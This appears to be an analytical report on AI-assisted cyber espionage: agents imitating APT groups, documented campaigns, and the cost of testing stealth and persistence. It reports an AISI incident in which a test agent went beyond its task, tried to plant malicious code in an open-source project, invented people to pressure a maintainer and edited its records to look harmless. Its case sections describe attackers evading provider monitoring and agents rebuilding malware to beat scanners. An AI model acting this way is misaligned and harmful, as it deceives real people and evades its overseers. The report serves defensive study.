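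APT29 is the most informative case because it is known for patience. Defenders noticed the agents imitating it after two hours in one run, 35 minutes in two others and 16 minutes in the fourth. But a six-hour run gives an agent no reason to be patient. The intruders in FireEye's network worked for three hours and then disappeared for a week. An agent that copied this behaviour would have spent nearly half of its run doing nothing, and would probably have scored worse.

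### Does imitation make attribution collapse?

The subtitle of *Synthetic APTs* refers to "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", meaning attribution based on an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures. The paper argues that if any attacker can tell an AI agent to behave like Lazarus, Lazarus's methods no longer identify it, and individuals can stage false-flag attacks that once required a state.

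The main evidence is a comparison with MITRE's catalogue. For each group, Balassone and colleagues listed the techniques its imitators used on the company network and counted how many appeared in MITRE's profile of that group. The share ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41).

These percentages show that most of what the imitators did was on their group's list, but they don't measure how much of the group's behaviour the imitators reproduced. Across all 20 runs, the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques that their group is known for and that the range made possible.

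A high match would matter more if the matching techniques were unusual. If a technique appears in 70% of Lazarus's intrusions and 60% of everyone else's, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds that Lazarus was responsible by only 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Ten such techniques, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by less than five. Testing whether an analyst would be fooled would also require comparing each agent with the other groups' profiles, to see, for example, whether the agent playing Lazarus looked more like Lazarus than like APT28.

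The study gives some reason to doubt that it would. All 20 agents began the same way, and most used the same management software on the company network. Some differences between the groups appeared later in the attack, but only when an agent got that far. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces bore little resemblance to the groups they were meant to imitate.

They see this as a second way attribution could collapse, since defenders can't tell attackers apart if they all behave alike. That worry is reasonable, but it differs from impersonation and is in some tension with it. If every agent leaves the same generic traces, an analyst who sees them has no particular reason to blame North Korea. The analyst would sensibly conclude that somebody used an AI agent, which is correct but less than an investigator wants to know.

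The similarity may also come partly from the experiment itself, because every attacker ran on the same model, with the same tools and the same software directing it. Real groups could use different models, write their own tools or give their agents much more detailed instructions. The researchers acknowledge this and report that a preliminary trial with different software, on a different network, again produced recognisable behaviour for APT28 and APT29, within the same 55–80% range. Finding the same pattern with other attacking models would be more informative.

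Habits of behaviour are also only one kind of evidence that investigators use, and the agents produced hardly any of the others. They wrote no custom malware and needed no rented servers or hijacked routers to reach their targets, and the researchers chose the victims. An attacker who wanted North Korea blamed for a real intrusion would still have to arrange the malware and infrastructure, and pick a victim that North Korea might plausibly attack.

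The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Alias Robotics makes both the software that directed the agents and alias2-mini, which it supplies to governments and other defenders. One of the other researchers works for the company that provided the ranges. The researchers nevertheless declare no competing interests. They do report several results unfavorable to the company, including alias2-mini's failure to detect an attacker that guessed 80,000 passwords. Their commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to be more careful with words such as "collapse" than with the numbers.

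Copying some of a group's publicly known habits for a few hours now takes little more than a written description and access to a model. Analysts should therefore give less weight in attribution to habits that anyone can read about on MITRE's website.

*Synthetic APTs* also did not test attribution directly. The same model that had played the attackers drafted the lists of techniques from the logs, and a human supervisor checked them. In a direct test, experienced analysts would receive these logs mixed with some from real intrusions, without being told which group each agent was imitating, and would say who they thought was responsible and how sure they were.

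## What have real attackers used AI for after breaking in?

Real attackers can choose which parts of an intrusion to give to an AI model, and until recently they seem to have handled most of the tradecraft themselves. But in several cases from 2026, AI agents helped intruders keep their access.

### What attackers ask for

Google's threat analysts have catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues used the catalogue to decide which kinds of attack to test, and published examples for each stage of the kill chain. At the installation stage, attackers wanted help installing an email add-in without the user noticing and making a company's network trust a certificate they had created. At the command-and-control (C2) stage, they wanted code for reading a machine's activity records remotely, commands for managing a company's accounts, and a way to check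 which addresses its administrators used.

A system administrator could have asked for most of these things. The help was also small, and a person still had to decide where to put a backdoor and when to use it. The catalogue records attempts, so it includes requests that did not help the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks and did not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

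Anthropic has published counts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, using MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
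| Impairing security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

In total, 84.4% of the accounts sought some kind of evasion. This may overstate how much tradecraft was involved, because the figure uses MITRE's old Defense Evasion category, which included one-off jobs such as disguising a program.

Guru and colleagues take the low figure for moving through networks as a sign that attackers rely less on AI once they are inside. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic banned some accounts before their owners got that far. Over the year, attackers shifted somewhat towards work inside networks, and more of the specialists among them used Claude to build C2 infrastructure.

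Google's reports describe a faster change. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed attackers' gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, all of which can happen before a break-in. By May, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale", and in the title of its November report it said that activity by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

### GTG-1002

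In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was misusing Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state, but publishes no evidence for this. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

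Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a backdoor account, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* notes that this checking slowed the campaign.

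In that example, Claude created the backdoor account, which is a simple form of persistence. But Anthropic found signs that the group handed its lasting access to other teams after collecting what it wanted in the first intrusions. Those teams may have worked by hand or used another model. The 80–90% figure therefore describes the intrusions Anthropic could see, and may leave out months of covert work afterwards.

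Claude's activity was also conspicuous. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. The group took more care to hide from Anthropic. Its operators claimed to work for security companies testing defences, and they split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, until Anthropic noticed the sustained activity. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

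### Upkeep without an operator

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), used AI for much more of its tradecraft. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, the group behind the SolarWinds compromise. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In July 2026, Microsoft separately reported on one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices.

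The group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware. If so, the agents rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it, then prepared the new version for use. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens automatically. AI workflows also registered web addresses, set up the servers behind the group's phishing emails and watched the command-and-control (C2) channels for newly compromised victims.

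The group used AI to register its own devices with victims' organisations so that it could keep access to their accounts. Automating this step makes it faster but does not necessarily reduce the attackers' risk of being caught, since an unexplained device registration exposed the SolarWinds intruders at FireEye.

People mainly refined the workflows when needed, and they chose every target. This is the strongest public evidence that AI can take over routine persistence and infrastructure work for a capable state group. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this could reverse the usual pattern in which each new detection forces an attacker to spend time on new tools. However, it doesn't report how long the group kept access to any victim.

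The benefit to a patient spy depends on how much of the risk of detection comes from malware scanners. Suppose they account for 40% of the 1% daily detection rate at the fisheries ministry. An agent that defeated every scanner would reduce the daily rate to 0.6%, and the chance of going undetected for all 540 days would rise from less than half a percent to about 4%. The remaining risk would come from odd logins, unusual traffic and bad luck. Each rebuilt program also adds a new file that somebody might notice.

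Google has reported that a suspected financially motivated attacker used AI agents to automate part of its covert infrastructure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents changed their network addresses and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. State groups pay contractors for comparable work, but the contractors have to sustain it for years.

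Lone attackers have also attempted persistence. A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist hid a backdoor on one victim's website and tampered with the backups, presumably so that restoring the site would also restore the backdoor. It is unclear whether Claude or the hacktivist came up with the idea.

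Many criminals have less use for such patience. Extortionists, for example, soon have to tell the victim about the theft. Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Some affiliates still created new credentials that would survive a password change.

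### Four days in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published research on an AI-run intrusion into an Asian government. Dream's blog post, the primary source for the case, doesn't name the country, but the *Financial Times* identified it as Taiwan. CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI-assisted attacks from overseas took place in July and said the affected agencies had "handled" them.

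Dream's findings, reported in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026), show that up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves of attacks over about four days. They compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When a route was blocked, the agents looked for another, and separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed. This rechecking addresses the false results that had slowed GTG-1002.

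Accounts differ on how far the intrusion spread. Lagonsin writes that it moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In the passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Dream describes the agents scanning these organisations for weaknesses, which does not amount to breaking in.

The attackers established persistent access to one government web application. Four days is too short to show whether they could have kept it. At the 5% daily detection rate implied by Mandiant's median time to detection for all intrusions, an intruder with no special skill has an 82% chance of going unnoticed for four days.

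People did the preparation. Dream said that a system this effective must be carefully adjusted to the task and to the way its agents coordinate, while one of its executives emphasised that every component was publicly available. Both can be true, but the need for careful adjustment suggests that the operators were skilled. Emphasising public availability is better marketing for Dream, which sells security to governments.

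The operators were less careful about their own security. Dream learned of the intrusion from an archive of 1,395 files that had surfaced online and recorded how the system assigned tasks. The language in the files suggested a Chinese-speaking operator, but Dream hasn't linked the intrusion to a state or a known group.

A newer case may turn out to be more serious. On December 4, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the AI tool, Artex, can automate attacks and help hackers target several organisations. Those abilities help with breaking in, but it is too early to know what part AI played afterwards.

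### What the provider sees

Most people use the strongest AI models through a provider, which runs the model on its own computers and can keep a record of each request. Such a record would be a serious security risk for a spy. If the service at the fisheries ministry asked a hosted model for advice throughout the talks, the provider could hold eighteen months of conversations about the victim, the methods and the service's fear of being identified.

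The provider can also ban the user, which interrupts the work, and may learn their identity. In its 2026 report, Anthropic traced one espionage group to operators who probably lived in Changsha, China. It identified two of them as undergraduates and knew that one was interviewing for a job at a security company.

Some attackers hide their identity by using stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and switched between them so that its requests mixed with those of the real owners. This hides who is sending the requests, but the provider still receives them and can study them.

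Attackers who use AI for intrusions can still make ordinary mistakes. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and the login details for several tools. The same person also ran a website for selling stolen card details under a name that imitated the French national police.

A more careful group could divide its work among several providers. Irregular points out that each provider would then see only plausible security tasks, and that even GTG-1002's campaign could be recognized only from the sequence of its requests. Attackers already combine models from different developers. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to rework exploits and write phishing pages. The campaign's servers also ran a previously undocumented C2 system, but the published account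 doesn't attribute its development to AI.

An attacker can avoid providers by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. No outside company then has a record of the requests or an account to ban. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will switch to open-weight models if those become about as cost-effective as hosted ones, if providers' safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

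The last condition may already hold for much tradecraft. Finding a new flaw in a well-defended system is hard, and a better model helps. Using a list of logins to work out when an office is busy is much easier, and a spy can wait a day for the answer. A patient intruder therefore loses less than most attackers by using a weaker model privately, and has more to lose from a provider's logs.

Attackers who run a model privately still leave records, because AI agents write a lot down. GTG-1002's system kept detailed notes so that operators could resume an attack or hand it to colleagues, and the agents in Taiwan left behind 1,395 files. Such notes are useful for a long campaign but can expose all of it if an operator stores them carelessly.

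### Who ends up in the public record

Nearly all the detailed evidence of how attackers use AI comes from cases where a provider caught them or they left something where others could find it.

| Case | How outsiders learned what AI did |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002, GTG-20006, GTG-50029, ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic investigated how they used Claude |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | An archive of the attackers' files surfaced online |
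| Thailand's finance ministry, July 2026 | The operator left a server open to the internet |
| Six Mexican government bodies, December 2025 to January 2026 | Conversations with the AI agent leaked |

In the Thai case, the security company Hunt.io found an AI agent exploring the ministry's network unattended. Hunt.io's report, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, describes stolen passwords and a previously unreported backdoor among the exposed files. Trend Micro reconstructed the Mexican intrusions, which took place over nine days. An AI agent helped at every stage from the first entry to moving between machines.

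The public record over-represents attackers with poor operational security, perhaps by a lot. Suppose 100 groups use AI after breaking in. Eighty are careless and each has a 60% chance of being publicly exposed, while the other 20 are careful and each has a 5% chance. The public would then learn of about 48 careless groups and one careful one, so careful groups would make up a fifth of the users but only about 2% of the known cases. If there were only five careful groups, the public would probably learn of none of them, and the record would look almost the same. We therefore can't tell from the record whether careful use of AI is common or rare.

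Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel it found, and says they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavy users. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1% over the year, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

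None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the help these models give with harmful cyber tasks. That may well explain why no cases appeared, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, so undetected misuse of these models remains possible.

Evidence from victims covers some attackers that AI providers don't see, but it reveals less about how those attackers used AI. The longest recent campaign with a reported role for AI is SilkParasite, which had been running against governments in Central Asia for nearly a year when the security company Bitdefender described it. Greig (2026) reports in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* that the hackers used AI at various points in developing their malware. Investigators can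 examine malware left on victims' machines, but those machines would hold no trace of it if the hackers had also asked a model on their own computers how to avoid attention.

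## Why does testing this tradecraft cost so much?

Few careful attackers appear in the public record, so it can't show how much AI helps them. A tester could measure this directly by giving a model access to a network, paying people to defend the network, and seeing how long the model keeps its access. But getting an answer with any confidence would take years of testing.

### 1,300 days without a detection

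Suppose a tester wants to show that a model hides as well as a patient spy, meaning that it has at least an even chance of lasting 300 days. That requires a daily detection rate of about 0.0023 or lower. The tester counts campaign-days, each of which is one day of one intrusion, and the defenders find nothing in *D* of them. By the survival formula, a constant daily rate *h* produces such a clean record with probability exp(−*hD*). With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that makes this probability less than 5%. The cut-off comes where

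exp(−*hD*) = 0.05, so *h* = ln 20 / *D*, or about 3/*D*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.0023 takes about 1,300 undetected days (3/0.0023), or roughly three and a half years.

AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times on its Zero Energy range, which at the median of 15.4 hours per run adds up to less than eight days of activity. Even if a SOC had watched all twelve runs and noticed nothing, the result would be consistent with a detection rate as high as 0.39 per day, at which defenders catch half of all intruders within two days.

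The figure of 1,300 days also assumes that the model is never detected during the test. A model with a true detection rate of exactly 0.0023 per day would avoid detection for that long only one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of doing so, it would need a true rate of about 0.00017, roughly one-thirteenth of the target. The tester could allow for one or two detections, but the test would then take about 2,060 days with one and 2,740 with two.

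Running several intrusions at once saves time only up to a point, because each run has to be long. Almost any intruder can go undetected for a day by doing nothing, and an analyst may not read an incriminating log until months later, so a tester couldn't use 1,300 one-day runs. Five runs of 300 days would be enough if nobody noticed any of them. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a 300-day test of the first model would have been mostly unfinished when the second came out.

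Showing that a model hides badly takes much less testing than showing that it hides well. At a daily rate of 0.0023, defenders would catch only about 5% of intruders in the first 22 days. If they catch the first one within that time, the tester can reject that rate with 95% confidence. In *Synthetic APTs*, the AI defenders often needed less than an hour. Testing therefore requires more work as models get better at hiding, which is about when the results start to matter.

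The result of a cheap test applies only to one agent with one set of instructions. Somebody else might get better tradecraft out of the same model by giving it better tools or more time to think. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes which tasks it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. A tester who stops an agent early to save money may therefore underestimate what it can do.

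### Paying the attacker and the defenders

The attacker's share of the cost is easier to estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost $168, which is about $11 an hour or $262 a day. At that price, 1,300 days would cost about $340,000. GPT-6 Astra's slower runs give a similar total, about $314,000.

This is only a rough illustration, because those agents worked continuously and a patient intruder wouldn't. An agent that worked three hours a week would cost about $6,000 over 1,300 days. An idle agent costs very little, while the people looking for it draw a salary whether or not it does anything.

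Staffing one desk day and night takes about five analysts, allowing for holidays and sickness. If we assume each analyst costs $100,000 a year with overheads, 1,300 days of cover costs about $1.8 million per desk, and a real SOC has more than one desk.

The same analysts could watch five networks at once, which would cut the wages to about $360,000 and the length of the test to 260 days. But a team that knows it is taking part in a test, with an intruder in every network, will look harder than usual. AI defenders would be cheaper and could work every day. If they used computing power at the same rate as the Zero Energy agents, they would add another $340,000 or so. The test would then measure how well the model hides from AI. That is useful if the SOCs it might face also rely on AI, but less useful if people make the decisions there.

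### Two defenders and one attacker

CISA already runs long, realistic tests with human attackers. In advisory AA26-237A, published on August 25, 2026, it described simultaneous exercises at two American organisations, one providing government services and the other handling water and wastewater. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), CISA's red team, a group of authorised attackers, used the same playbook against both.

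Staff at the water organisation noticed the first malicious program and disconnected three infected computers from the network, in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Nobody at the government body responded, and the red team eventually read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the government body did not know about the intrusion until CISA told it afterwards.

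Testers would have rated this red team nearly undetectable if they had used only the government body, and hopeless if they had used only the water organisation. If half of all SOCs were like the government body's and half like the water organisation's, an intruder who picked targets at random and took no special care would have about an even chance of lasting 300 days, the same as the patient spy. A tester therefore has to spread the 1,300 days over many defenders and report the results for each, because a good score may only mean that the SOC was weak.

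The exercises also show why realistic background activity matters. The government body's tools raised alerts about the red team but rated them low or medium. Those alerts were mixed in with thousands of false alarms from ordinary business, many of them rated higher. Suppose a SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day and has time to read 200, chosen at random, so that it has a 10% chance of reading any particular alert. In a range with no employees, the intruder's alert might be the only one that day, and the SOC would be sure to read it.

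To reproduce this, a range needs simulated staff who install software, forget passwords and go on holiday for months without obvious repetition. It also needs some disorder. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists isolated teams, sprawling technology and blind spots in cloud systems among the problems that stop organisations from catching intruders. At the government body, defenders investigating one server couldn't work out who owned it or what it was for, so they closed the alert as a false alarm.

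Even the technical part takes specialists to build, and Zero Energy took five months to build. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build it, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom networks and managed hosting in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, but gives no prices. It also advertises "known completion paths", which make a break-in easier to score. Nobody can draw up such a path for staying hidden, because that task has no last step.

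### What counts as a detection

The government body's tools raised an alert about the red team, but its staff did nothing. This counts as a detection if the term means that an alert appeared, but not if it means that somebody acted on the alert. The choice of definition could move the measured daily detection rate from one extreme to the other, even if the intruder's actions stayed the same.

Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, scored the exercises by whether each organisation spotted and stopped the attack. Both failed by another criterion, because CISA's red team eventually took full control of each organisation's account management system and reached sensitive business systems. The water organisation's staff caught the red team again at the gateway to the industrial equipment, but by then they had lost control of the accounts.

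A program can test whether the agent's access still works on day 100 and record when a defender first files a report. It is much harder to automate judging whether the report describes the intruder or a false alarm, or whether defenders who removed one backdoor knew there was another. A tester has to write rules for such cases in advance and then pay somebody to read the logs.

### What long exercises cost

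CISA's earlier SILENTSHIELD exercise came closer to testing persistence, since one of its stated purposes was to measure how long an intruder could remain in a network. In 2023, a red team attacked a large US government agency without warning its defenders (CISA, 2024). The exercise took about eight months, including three spent working with the agency to improve its defences.

Defenders did not notice the red team in the roughly five months before that. After reaching its main objectives, the team began imitating less skilled attackers to attract attention, and still nobody noticed. A fault in one of its programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. Weak monitoring clearly explains part of why the team went undetected.

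Unlike real spies, testers on a live network also have to warn people about real threats they see, even if the warning might spoil the test. The red team told its contacts at the agency about the flaw it had used to get in, because a real attacker might use it too. The agency took over two weeks to install the available fix, and CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw.

European rules set a minimum length for tests of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target them. Gathering intelligence on those attackers typically takes about four weeks, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The attack must then last at least 12 weeks, under the article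 reproduced by Springlex (2025).

These tests involve many people besides the red team. An outside company gathers the intelligence, a small control team inside the firm runs the test, and the authority should assign at least two test managers. The firm's defenders aren't told about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert. The red team works on live systems, where it could crash something important or expose data. The Commission wants to restrict the tests to firms for which they are justified.

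BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a company's compliance guide, gives unofficial estimates of €150,000–500,000 for a typical budget and 9–14 months for the whole process. At those prices, matching the 1,300 days would take 16 tests of the minimum length, all unnoticed, and cost between €2.4 million and €8 million.

| Exercise | Campaign-days | Highest daily rate that fits no detections |
|---|---|---|
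| Twelve 15.4-hour runs | 7.7 | 0.39 |
| One DORA test of minimum length | 84 | 0.036 |
| SILENTSHIELD, before the collaboration | about 150 | 0.02 |
| Tester's target | 1,300 | 0.0023 |
| One five-year stay, as at some Volt Typhoon victims | 1,825 | 0.0016 |

A full DORA test without a detection would therefore show only that the red team did somewhat better than the typical intruder in Mandiant's figures, whose median dwell time implies a rate of 0.05. DORA exists to make banks more resilient, so this limit isn't a fault. The Commission's list of red-team tasks runs from reconnaissance to reaching the agreed target, and has no separate stage for staying there.

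### Relays and investigators

Keeping access and avoiding detection are cheaper to test than covert infrastructure, because a tester can study them inside a closed network. Covert infrastructure would normally connect to the internet, where an agent building it would deal with hosting companies that want payment and may close its accounts. The agent might also hijack strangers' devices, which no tester could properly allow.

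The alternative is to simulate that part of the internet as well. The simulation would need companies that keep records, defenders who block addresses and tell each other about them, and researchers who scan for suspicious servers. It would also have to take addresses away every few weeks, as happens to real relay networks, or it would leave out most of the work.

Testing attribution avoidance also requires an opponent, in this case analysts who try to identify the attacker. Their time is expensive. About a hundred people worked on FireEye's investigation of the 2020 intrusion into its own network, which would cost about $830,000 a month at the wage assumed above. Most tests would need far fewer analysts, but those analysts would also need evidence for comparison, such as files on earlier intrusions by several groups. They could infer very little about who was responsible from a single intrusion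 by an unknown agent with no history and no plausible motive.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

An agent tested for months also has more time to do something its testers didn't intend. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this happening in a much shorter test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in total, to compare the ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

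Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included at least one such action. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

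No agent broke out of AISI's test environment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Mistakes in some task instructions led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task, though some agents did so even with correct instructions. AISI still can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

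Inventing identities and rewriting a record are both ways of avoiding blame, so the AISI incident is some evidence that a model will try this kind of tradecraft without being told to when a task is hard enough. The agents in *Synthetic APTs*, by contrast, didn't clean up their traces, even while playing groups known for doing so. The AISI agent wasn't especially good at this tradecraft. Its use of the anonymity service Tor alerted AISI's security team on July 28, up to three days after the behaviour began. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

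One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The 1,300 days can be added together only if the runs are independent. If one agent can learn from another's experience, twenty simultaneous intrusions may provide much less information than twenty independent ones.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On October 1, about nine weeks after the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. Several of its teams had worked on changes to the testing, with support from the NCSC. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests while they run, and has reassessed how it designs them. Test designs should assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its task, and AISI promised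 extra checks that the intended route to a solution works.

OpenAI is also reviewing how outside companies test its models. CyberScoop reports that the review will cover requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

These precautions are sensible, but they make tradecraft harder to test. With less internet access, the tester has to simulate more of the covert infrastructure. Live monitoring means paying for a second set of watchers for all 1,300 days. Because the test rewards the agent for deceiving the range's simulated SOC, these watchers have to allow that deception. For safety, they must also see everything the agent does and stop it at once if it tries to deceive a real person.

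### Cheaper designs

Testers can save time by starting in the middle of a campaign. CISA did this at the water organisation. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that after defenders stopped the first intrusion, the red team started again from an assumed breach, as though it had already got in. DORA tests allow something similar, called a "leg-up", when the red team gets stuck.

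A tester could give the AI agent a working foothold and six months of notes. This uses the campaign-days where they are most needed, but it leaves out the risks of getting in and setting up. Suppose those early steps carry a total risk of 0.5 on the scale of the survival formula, and the 300 quiet days afterwards add 0.3. The chance of staying hidden is then 74% for the quiet days alone, but 45% for the whole campaign. The agent also doesn't choose its own hiding place or rent its own servers, so the test misses any mistakes it might have made in doing so.

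Compressing time, as *CyberPersistBench* does with its scripted disruptions, saves more. At twenty times normal speed, the eighteen months at the fisheries ministry would take 27 days and the 1,300 days would take 65.

Human analysts can't keep up when a test compresses time twentyfold. A SOC that normally reads 10% of its alerts would read only 0.5%, and the agent would look much stealthier than it is. Compression therefore works best with AI defenders, which a tester can speed up too. A compressed test still can't show whether an agent would leave a network alone for a real week, since a week on the test's clock lasts less than nine hours.

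A tester can also record one intrusion and replay it to many detection teams. After a DORA test, the attackers and defenders review the attack together so the defenders can learn from it. To measure detection, the tester would mix an agent's recorded activity with ordinary logs and ask each team to find the intruder. If twenty teams of five each spent a week on it, their time would cost about $190,000 at the assumed wage. The results would show how much detection depends on the SOC, and CISA's pair of exercises suggests that it depends a great deal.

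Twenty teams reading the same 65-day record wouldn't amount to 1,300 independent days, however. They would all be judging the same run, so one glaring mistake by the agent, or the lucky absence of one, could affect every team's result. The teams would also know that they were looking for an intruder. And a recorded intruder can't go quiet when an analyst starts asking questions, as the SolarWinds group might have, or plant a new backdoor during the investigation, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did.

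The DORA rules include a method called "catch-and-release", in which defenders who detect the red team let it carry on. The Commission allows this only as a last resort. An AI tester who used it routinely could collect several detections from each run instead of ending the run at the first. But the intruder never has to regain lost access, and defenders who have caught it once know roughly what to look for.

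Blind attribution tasks would fill the largest gap for the least money. Analysts would receive case files from AI agents and from real groups, without knowing which were which, and would name a suspect and say how confident they were. Suppose they name the right group in 60% of ordinary cases, and the tester wants to know whether an agent's disguise lowers that to 40%. By a standard calculation, the tester would need about 95 files of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each file takes an analyst a day, the 190 files would cost roughly $86,000 in wages, far less than running a security operations center for three and a half years.

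That price excludes the cost of producing the files, and the analysts would see only what the tester put in them. Files from a range would contain no records of rented servers, payments or intercepted phone calls, and the tester would have chosen the victims. The task could show whether a model can fool an analyst who works from logs, but not whether it would fool an intelligence agency, which may have a source in the attacker's office.

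## What happened when export controls tried to define this tradecraft?

Governments tried to define dangerous cyber ability before AI developers did. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for running "intrusion software". Companies can still send controlled items abroad, but they need a government licence first. Wassenaar can't bind its members, so each country has to write the controls into its own law.

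The Wassenaar negotiators had commercial spyware in mind. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how repressive governments used Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents during the Arab Spring. One product, FinFisher, was advertised as able to get past 40 antivirus systems. According to IFEX (2013), a network of free-expression groups, Britain's original proposal was about "Advanced Persistent Threat Software". The negotiators were therefore trying to describe the tools of patient, hidden intruders, whom most AI thresholds leave out.

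### What counted as intrusion software

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reprints the definition in full. To meet it, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that outsiders can give it instructions.

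| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | Products that watch a device's behaviour, such as antivirus software, firewalls and intrusion detection systems |
| Protective countermeasures | Techniques for running code safely, such as isolating a program from the rest of the machine |
| Exclusions | Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, software for running virtual machines, copy protection, and software that owners install to track their equipment |

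The definition covers hiding from security software, which is part of operational security, but a program that defeats a protection without hiding also qualifies. Duration doesn't matter, so an exploit that runs for a second counts the same as a backdoor that lasts five years. The definition doesn't mention relays or attribution.

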